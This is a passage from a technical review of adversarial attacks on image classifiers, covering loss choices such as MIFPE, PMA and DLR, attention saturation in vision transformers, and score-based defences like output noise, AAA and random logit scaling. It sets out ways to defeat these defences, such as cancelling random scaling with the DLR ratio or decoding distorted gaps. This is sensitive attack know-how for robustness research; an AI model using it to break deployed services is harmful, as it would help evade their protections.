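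### Weights on the wrong classes

The class-weighting effect would produce the same curve in every number format. This is an inference from the formula for the weights, and Yu and Xu do not test it. When $T$ is near zero, the attack weights the wrong classes almost equally, and when $T$ is large, it behaves like PGD on the margin loss. The attack may work best at values in between.

Other work has derived both extremes of temperature. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) treats the margin loss as a special case of cross-entropy with a temperature. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies targeted attacks on ImageNet, where a very high temperature gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. Minimizing cross-entropy then moves the input almost exactly in the direction that raises the target's logit.

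MIFPE also changes the weights as the attack proceeds. The table gives the runner-up's weight divided by the third class's, first for the toy picture at the start, then for the same picture after three steps, and finally for the original logits multiplied by 10:

| Logits | Gap | Cross-entropy | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| (3.1, 2.9, 1) | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13,000 |
| (40, 20, 10) | 20 | 22,000 | 1.6 |

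MIFPE pushes toward several wrong classes at once when the input is far from the decision boundary. Near the boundary, it puts nearly all the weight on the class closest to overtaking the correct one, while cross-entropy still directs part of each step toward the others. This may be why cross-entropy stalls just short of the boundary. The margin loss concentrates on the runner-up from the start, and on TRADES it gained 1.3 points over cross-entropy, compared with 2.0 for MIFPE.

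In another experiment, Yu and Xu multiplied the logits by a number chosen so that only some of the classes escaped underflow, and the attack grew stronger as they included more classes. They conclude that a loss should not discard any logits. But including another class required a smaller multiplier, which also moved weight from the runner-up to the classes already included. These changes in weight probably strengthened the attack, since the added class had a weight close to the smallest positive number the format can represent and can hardly have had any influence.

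Attacking a two-class network would help separate the rounding explanation from the class-weighting one. With only one wrong class, rescaling can't change any class weights, so any advantage of MIFPE at gaps well below the underflow limit would have to come from rounding. Yu and Xu used a two-class problem to calculate errors but report no attack on one. On a ten-class network, an attacker could compare cross-entropy in double precision with MIFPE in single precision. If MIFPE still did better, rounding could not be the reason. The double-precision run on TRADES comes close to this test, and its result supports the class-weighting explanation.

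Yu and colleagues kept the rounding explanation in their 2025 analysis and used it to choose $T$. They assume that rounding adds an error of up to a fixed size, such as $2^{-23}$ in single precision, so the relative error is smallest when the signal is largest. Before the attack succeeds, they therefore pick the $T$ that maximises

$$g(T) = \frac{T}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{(1)})$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the largest probability after rescaling. With two classes the best value is about 1.28. The assumption of a fixed error is doubtful, because floating-point numbers keep about the same number of digits whatever their size. Making a gradient a thousand times larger usually makes its rounding error a thousand times larger too.

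The new choice of $T$ lowered measured accuracy only slightly compared with $T = 1$, by at most 0.19 points and usually by less than 0.1. But on both ImageNet models it made the attack slightly weaker.

### A margin between probabilities

The probability margin attack (PMA) of 2024 does well without controlling the scale of the logits at all. Its loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the probability of the correct class:

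$$L = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$$

Carlini and Wagner had avoided probabilities because the softmax saturates, so it is surprising that this works. The gradient suggests a reason. Let $d = p_y - p_{(2)}$ be the correct class's lead over the runner-up in probability. While the classification is correct, the weights on the logits are

- $-p_y(1 - d)$ for the correct class
- $p_{(2)}(1 + d)$ for the runner-up
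- $p_i\, d$ for every other class

As the input approaches the boundary, $d$ and the weights on the other classes go to zero. The runner-up has 6.4 times the third class's weight at logits (4, 2, 1) and 78 times at (3.1, 2.9, 1). PMA therefore concentrates on the top two classes near the boundary, as MIFPE does, though less sharply.

PMA's developers compared it with older attacks on 29 leading RobustBench models. With the same search method, PMA's loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss on every model. Its accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 points below the best of these three, with the largest difference on ImageNet.

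Under plain PGD, however, MIFPE was stronger than the new loss on 28 of the 29 models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The full attack, PMA, beat MIFPE because it combines the new loss with the two-stage search of Ma and colleagues, which first works on one term of the margin and then on both. Its lead on the same 28 models was at most 0.53 points. On the remaining model, an ImageNet model that mixes two classifiers, PMA lowered accuracy to 58.65%, compared with 62.53% for MIFPE.

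With 100 steps, PMA matched or slightly beat AutoAttack on three of the ten CIFAR-10 models and took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD made PMA stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time AutoAttack needed.

The 29 models include none of the saturated defences from 2019. PMA would probably fail on those, because its weights underflow at the same gap as those of cross-entropy. GAMA-PGD, an attack from 2020, gives some evidence for this. It also maximises a margin between probabilities, with an extra term early in the search, and in Yu and Xu's tests it left Atzmon's model with 79.69% accuracy, about as poor a result as that of cross-entropy. An attacker could guard against this by rescaling the logits before calculating the probabilities.

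### Cross-entropy first, then the DLR loss

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, combined two existing losses in one run. Their simplest version uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient of Auto-PGD and the DLR loss from then on. Auto-PGD's first step is twice the perturbation limit, so this gradient moves almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range.

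A second version, called A+, starts the main phase with a few steps that push the picture away from the tenth most likely class $t$. These steps maximise the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

This lowers the correct logit, as an attacker wants, because the denominator outweighs the numerator, which alone would raise it. If the correct logit is 4, the third and fourth largest are 1.5 and 0.5, and the tenth is −2, the fraction is 6/3 = 2. Differentiating it gives equal weights to lowering the correct logit, lowering the tenth, raising the third and raising the fourth. The runner-up has no weight. These steps therefore seem to draw the attack towards classes that the ordinary DLR loss would ignore. After a few steps the tenth class stops changing, and the attack returns to the usual DLR loss.

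On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy, one run of 100 steps left the following accuracies:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on seven of the eight networks tested this way, and within 0.7 points on the eighth. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss for starting and DLR for continuing, but the table supports only the conclusion about continuing. Starting with the DLR loss also improved a cross-entropy attack, from 70.28% to 69.55%, and did so on all eight networks. Changing losses seems to help in either order, so a broad search followed by a narrow one can't fully explain the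 improvement.

The software may also have a side effect. Auto-PGD measures its progress by the highest loss so far, and any cross-entropy value is higher than the DLR loss of a correctly classified picture. If the program keeps the first cross-entropy value as the highest loss, no later picture can count as an improvement until the attack succeeds. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't say whether they recalculated that value.

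PMA's developers tested four of the same networks, which allows a rough comparison. MIFPE here uses plain PGD, and every attack except AutoAttack ran for 100 steps:

| Network | DLR | MIFPE | A+ | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 68.23% | 67.51% | 67.44% | 67.33% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 71.61% | 70.82% | 70.74% | 70.67% | 70.70% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 39.59% | 39.05% | 38.94% | 38.92% | 38.79% |
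| CIFAR-100, larger | 43.92% | 43.03% | 42.88% | 42.83% | 42.68% |

The three newer attacks are within 0.2 points of each other, even though PMA is the only one without protection against large logits, so this protection apparently matters very little on leading models like these. Adding A+ to a targeted attack also gains almost nothing, so its main advantage is speed.

### Saturation inside vision transformers

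A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Each attention block decides how much each patch should draw on every other patch. It compares a list of numbers for each patch, the query, with another list for each patch, the key, and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\lambda\, Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

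Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, the keys and the information to be mixed, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. Normally $\lambda = 1$. If one score is much larger than the rest, this softmax saturates as the final softmax does, and changing the attack's loss cannot fix this.

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured the difference between the two largest scores in a normally trained network. The difference reached about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth, and single precision underflows at a difference of 103. They then attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with smaller values of $\lambda$. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 61.10% to 59.43% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and rose to 66.78% with $\lambda = 10$.

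Their full method, Adaptive Attention Scaling, looks for a separate $\lambda$ for each block. It picks values that change the network's internal features as much as possible, and then runs an ordinary attack on the rescaled network:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary | With adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.48% | 61.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 61.10% | 58.01% |
| Margin loss | 59.98% | 57.73% |
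| DLR loss | 60.03% | 57.94% |

The effect is much smaller than on Atzmon's model, probably because the gradient has routes other than the attention weights. Even when all those weights are frozen, information still flows through $V$ and through connections that bypass the block.

Rescaling attention changes the network itself, whereas rescaling the logits leaves every decision the same. Clean accuracy fell from 87.43% to 87.31%, so the table compares attacks on slightly different classifiers. Running the altered pictures through the original network would show whether they fool it too. Brendel and Bethge did this in 2017 with pictures from their softened copy.

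It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from underflow. Jain and Dutta measured the large scores in a normally trained network, not the one they attacked. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.0001 should make such scores nearly equal, yet the attacked network still had 86.23% clean accuracy, so its accuracy can't depend much on the exact attention weights. An attack in double precision, where the limit is 744, would test the explanation directly without altering the network.

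There is better evidence of some gradient masking. An adversarially trained transformer kept some accuracy under 20 steps of PGD even at a perturbation limit of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale. With adaptive scaling, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero at a limit of about 60.

Jain and Dutta also used the method in training, adjusting the scaling factors every few epochs. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD fell from 59.12% to 58.12%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.14% to 56.61%. Masked gradients usually produce the reverse pattern, with gains under PGD and losses under better attacks. With TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.03% to 57.34%. The improvement is probably real, even if underflow turns out not to be its cause.

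## Random noise and random scaling of a model's output scores, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who has a model's weights can rescale its logits, but someone attacking an online service usually sees only the scores it returns. Since 2020 researchers have tried to stop attackers of the second kind by adding noise to the scores, distorting them, or multiplying the logits by a random number. Standard score-based attacks fail more often against these defences, but nearly all adversarial examples remain. An attacker who receives randomly scaled logits can also cancel the scaling with one division.

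### The defenders' case

Score-based attacks such as Square keep a random change to the image only if it shrinks the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran Square on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy fell from 94.78% on clean images to 39.38% after 100 queries per image and 0.09% after 2,500. Decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class, need thousands of queries to succeed often.

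Chen and colleagues argue that a defender can exploit this difference. If the scores are misleading, the attack slows down or fails, while ordinary users still get the right class. The defender can add the change to any finished model without retraining it. Adversarial training has the more ambitious goal of removing adversarial examples, but slowing an attack still helps a service that charges for queries or watches for suspicious ones. If the defence leaves the predicted classes unchanged, though, an attacker can always switch to a decision-based attack, so the number of queries that attack needs limits what the defence can achieve.

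### Adding noise

Liang and Samavi (2020), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, called their defence Noisy Logit, but it adds the noise to the picture:

$$z' = z(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is a fresh list of random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They decided against adding noise directly to the logits because an attacker could average it out over many queries.

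They combined the noise with a vote among 50 networks and tested it on pictures made to fool single networks in the group. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 89.3% of these pictures without noise and 88.0% with it. On MNIST, they also tested pictures that added together the changes made against three networks. Noise raised accuracy on these from 22.2% to 72.2%, but the test started from only 20 pictures. Neither kind of attack averaged repeated answers.

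Others did add noise to the output. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) returns $F(x) + v$, where $F(x)$ is the model's list of scores and $v$ is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add such noise only when the highest score is at or below a threshold $\theta$:

$$F'(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_i F_i(x) > \theta \\ F(x) + v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

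They describe this as adding noise to the logits, but $F$ is the softmax output, so they are adding it to the probabilities. They reason that clean images rarely get low scores, while an attack has to pass through a region of low confidence to reach another class. On ImageNet, with $\theta = 0.3$ and a noise level of 0.1, four targeted score-based attacks succeeded on at most 8% of images, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The noise can change the predicted class, so it also disturbs decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump, whose success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

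With a threshold of 0.3, the defence adds no noise to a picture on the boundary between two classes if its probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. This matters most for untargeted attacks, which can cross whichever boundary is nearest. On MNIST, the untargeted Square attack succeeded on 89% of pictures with a threshold of 0.5, but on only 10% with a threshold of 0.7.

### Why averaging removes the noise

The averaging attack, also called expectation over transformation, sends the same picture $k$ times and averages the answers. With noise on the output, the average is

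$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(F(x) + v_j\big) = F(x) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j$$

Averaging the scores from $k$ queries on the same input leaves the true scores $F(x)$ unchanged and partly cancels the noise. The averaged noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so a noise level of 0.1 falls to 0.02 after 25 queries and 0.01 after 100.

Aithal and Li also clip noisy scores to the range 0 to 1, which biases the average. At their noise level, a true probability of 0 averages about 0.04. But the average still rises with the true score, so the attacker can tell which of two pictures scores higher. The two adaptive attacks they describe use more queries or a different step size, and neither averages the answers. Extra queries help little if the attack treats each noisy answer as exact.

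An attack that needed 50 queries would need 5,000 if it averaged 100 answers each time, which is about as many as a decision-based attack needs. Additive noise can therefore considerably increase the number of queries an attack needs without making the model any more robust.

### A distorted score that never varies

Chen and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by leaving out the randomness. Their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), returns the same wrong score every time. It divides the possible logit gaps $\Delta$ into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction of change inside each one:

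$$\Delta' = c - \alpha(\Delta - c), \qquad c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{\Delta}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

The number $c$ is the midpoint of the interval, and the standard settings are $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$. For the logits (4, 2, 1), the true gap is 2, so $c = 3$ and the reported gap is 4. If the attacker finds a change that reduces the true gap to 1.4, the reported gap rises to 4.6, so the attack discards this useful change. The predicted class stays the same because the reported gap stays positive. A second part of the method adjusts the logits so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

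The defended CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of the Square attack at the usual limit of 8/255, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. The defense did not reduce clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues state that AAA does not protect against white-box, transfer or decision-based attacks. They add that AAA would undesirably raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack, meaning that the increase would be apparent robustness.

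An attacker who notices the reversal can simply look for changes that increase the reported gap. In a test with 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore offered a second version, in which the reported gap rises and falls within each interval:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\tau \sin\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(\Delta - c)}{\tau}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

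Searching in the opposite direction lowered this version's accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%, but the attack used just 100 queries and never changed direction.

Two teams later tailored attacks to AAA. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) made the Square attack switch between lowering and raising the reported gap whenever it stopped making progress. On one ImageNet network, this change reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version of AAA, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the original version. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran a similar attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the sine version. It succeeded on 81.42% of pictures, compared with 45.80% for the standard Square attack. Successful attacks still took much longer with AAA, averaging about 2,950 queries instead of 115.

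With the original version, an attacker who knows $\tau$ may not need to search. When $\alpha = 1$, applying the formula a second time recovers the true gap. For example, a reported gap of 4.6 becomes 3 − (4.6 − 3) = 1.4. The adjustment for confidence would add small errors. The idea follows directly from the formula, but none of these papers tests it.

Fu, Guo and Luo replaced AAA's curve with one full of jumps. Each interval alternates between narrow strips where the reported gap rises with the true gap and strips where it falls, which is meant to trap an attacker searching in either direction. On the network above, their defence kept 66.3% accuracy under the most effective of four search strategies. They considered choosing the rising or falling branch at random, but rejected it because repeated queries would expose both answers. They estimated that seeing both would take five queries on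 average when the odds are even, but the correct figure is three, the average number of fair coin flips needed to see both sides.

Their chosen version has a similar weakness. If $h$ is the setting that separates the branches, the falling branch always gives values in the bottom $h$ of an interval and the rising branch gives values above that. With the standard $h = 0.3$ and $\tau = 6$, a true gap of 2 might produce a reported gap of 3.2. This is more than 1.8, so it must come from the rising branch, and the attacker can solve for the true gap:

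$$\Delta = 6 \times \frac{3.2/6 - 0.3}{0.7} = 2$$

An attacker who knows the two settings could therefore decode the gap from one answer. Fu, Guo and Luo measured success only for attackers who search without decoding. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes another defence of this kind, which chooses the output probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points away from the true one.

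### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues returned to randomness, but they multiply the logits instead of adding to them:

$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b), \quad 0 < a < b$$

A new $m$ is drawn uniformly between $a$ and $b$ for each query. The tested ranges included 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. Scaling the logits by a positive $m$ preserves their order, so clean accuracy does not change.

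They attacked the ResNet-18 with Square on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation limit was 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale, larger than the usual 8.

| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Square success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Noise on the picture, weaker | −0.78 points | 89.84% |
| Noise on the picture, stronger | −3.44 points | 79.02% |
| Noise on the logits | −0.44 points | 66.19% |
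| Random factor, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.85% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.05% |

Dashtbani and colleagues call the logit noise the boundary defence but mention no confidence threshold, so their version may differ from Aithal and Li's.

Random scaling works because one very low draw of the multiplier $m$ gives the attack a falsely small gap to beat, and the attack then rejects nearly every improvement. Suppose the true gap is 2 and $m = 0.5$, so the reported gap is 1. If the attack then finds a better image with a true gap of 1.4, it keeps the image only if $1.4m$ is below 1, which means $m$ must be below 0.71. The chance of that is about 2% when $m$ ranges from 0.5 to 10, and 0.02% when it ranges from 0.5 to 1,000.

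This also explains why a larger query budget hardly helps. In a separate test with the wider range, Square succeeded on 44.5% of pictures with 1,000 queries and 46.17% with 10,000. More queries don't restart a stalled search, so this small increase is weak evidence about whether another method would find an adversarial example, though Dashtbani and colleagues take it as a sign of genuine robustness.

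### Cancelling the random factor

Multiplying the logits $z$ by $m$ removes no adversarial examples, because $mz$ and $z$ have the same largest entry for every image. An attacker who has the weights can skip the multiplication. A decision-based attacker sees the same predicted labels as before, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge.

A score-based attacker can also remove the factor by using the DLR loss, a ratio of two logit differences in which $m$ cancels, so $\mathrm{DLR}(mz) = \mathrm{DLR}(z)$. If the true logits are (4, 2, 1) and $m = 7.3$, the model returns (29.2, 14.6, 7.3), and the attacker computes −14.6/21.9 = −0.667, the same value as without the defence. This takes one query, and the attacker doesn't need to know $m$ or its range. If Square used this loss, it would make the same choices with the defence on or off, apart from rounding differences.

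Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, receives the scaled logits, and does not know $m$. These assumptions are enough for the cancellation, but neither their main tests nor their appendices include an attack that normalises the logits, so the cancellation has been derived from the formula but not measured. An experiment is also needed to show how well Square works with the DLR loss, although that loss changes sign on exactly the same pictures as the margin.

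A model that returns probabilities gives away almost as much. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every class, so this number disappears from any difference:

$$\frac{\log p'_{(1)} - \log p'_{(2)}}{\log p'_{(1)} - \log p'_{(3)}} = \frac{m(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}{m(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})} = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

With $m = 3$, the logits (4, 2, 1) give probabilities of about 0.9974, 0.00247 and 0.000123. The logarithm of the first probability exceeds those of the other two by 6 and 9, and the ratio of these differences is again 0.667.

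Rounding can prevent this. In single precision a probability underflows to zero when its logit is about 103 below the largest, and a service that prints four decimals loses it at a distance of about 10. For the logits (4, 2, 1), the third class's probability survives only if $3m$ is below the limit. The expected number of queries until the attacker gets a usable answer is then:

| What the model returns | Factor from 0.5 to 10 | Factor from 0.5 to 1,000 |
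|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities, single precision | 1 | about 30 |
| Probabilities, four decimals | about 3 | about 360 |

Four decimals also make the ratio less exact, so the attacker would do worse than the last row shows. With only two classes, the probabilities depend only on the product of $m$ and the logit gap, so the attacker can't separate the two from one answer and would have to average over several.

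The wider range therefore protects the model mostly by saturating the softmax, which also makes the scores useless to honest users. Dashtbani and colleagues found that calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.68% to 4.48%. The network was wrong on 4.47% of pictures, so a model with 100% confidence in every prediction would have almost the same calibration error. A service willing to accept that could return only the predicted class, leaving a score-based attacker with no scores to use.

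### Averaging against random scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging. The table gives Square's success rate for different numbers of queries per step. The first two columns of figures come from 2,000 pictures and the last two from 1,000, so small differences between the two pairs of columns mean little.

| Defence | 1 query | 10 queries | 25 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
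| Noise on the picture, weaker | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 83.69% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.51% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 84.36% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% | 74.07% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% | 73.24% |

At ten queries, random scaling looks like a far better defense than logit noise, with the attack succeeding on 42.53% of the pictures rather than 69.91%. By 25 queries, the attack succeeds on three quarters of the pictures even with the wider range of scaling factors. The average of many random factors is close to a constant, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not disrupt the search.

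Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that a wider range of scaling factors forces the attacker to average more answers. The wider range should make little difference if the attacker averages logits, because the average of ten factors typically varies by about 17% for the narrower range and 18% for the wider one. The attack's success at ten queries differed between the two ranges, which suggests that it averaged probabilities, most of which had saturated, but this is not clear from the paper.

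They accept that averaging over enough repeated queries could remove the randomness, but reply that the extra queries require more resources and make the attacker easier to detect. That is a fair defence against averaging, but it does not apply to an attacker who divides the logits, which needs no extra queries.

Researchers disagree about whether defences should use randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues present their successful attack on AAA as a reason to prefer randomised defences. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible, because it can make a defence less secure and harder to evaluate. When noise can change the predicted class, an attacker can keep submitting the same picture until it works. If the picture fools the model 10% of the time,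 22 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one success. Random scaling avoids this problem because it never changes the class, but it does make evaluation harder, since the result depends heavily on how the attacker handles $m$.

### How randomised smoothing differs

Randomised smoothing also relies on noise, but it adds the noise to the picture and changes how the model decides. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the network gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. Suppose the leading class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then the answer is the same for every picture within a straight-line distance of

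$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the distance is 0.64 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Liang and Samavi adapted this guarantee to their group of networks from a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each class can't change much between them. It holds against any attacker, including one who has the model's weights. Noise on the output can't give such a guarantee because it depends only on the network's scores for a single picture, not on its scores for nearby ones.

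An attacker who averages repeated queries recovers the undefended model's scores if the noise is on the output. With smoothing, the defender already takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so averaging only gives the attacker a better estimate of that vote.

Certifying a picture takes extra computation, and the certified radius is often small. Liang and Samavi used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. With that many copies and the noise level they chose for CIFAR-10, 0.03, the largest distance the formula can certify is about 0.10, even if every copy gets the same class. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a picture by the usual 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74.
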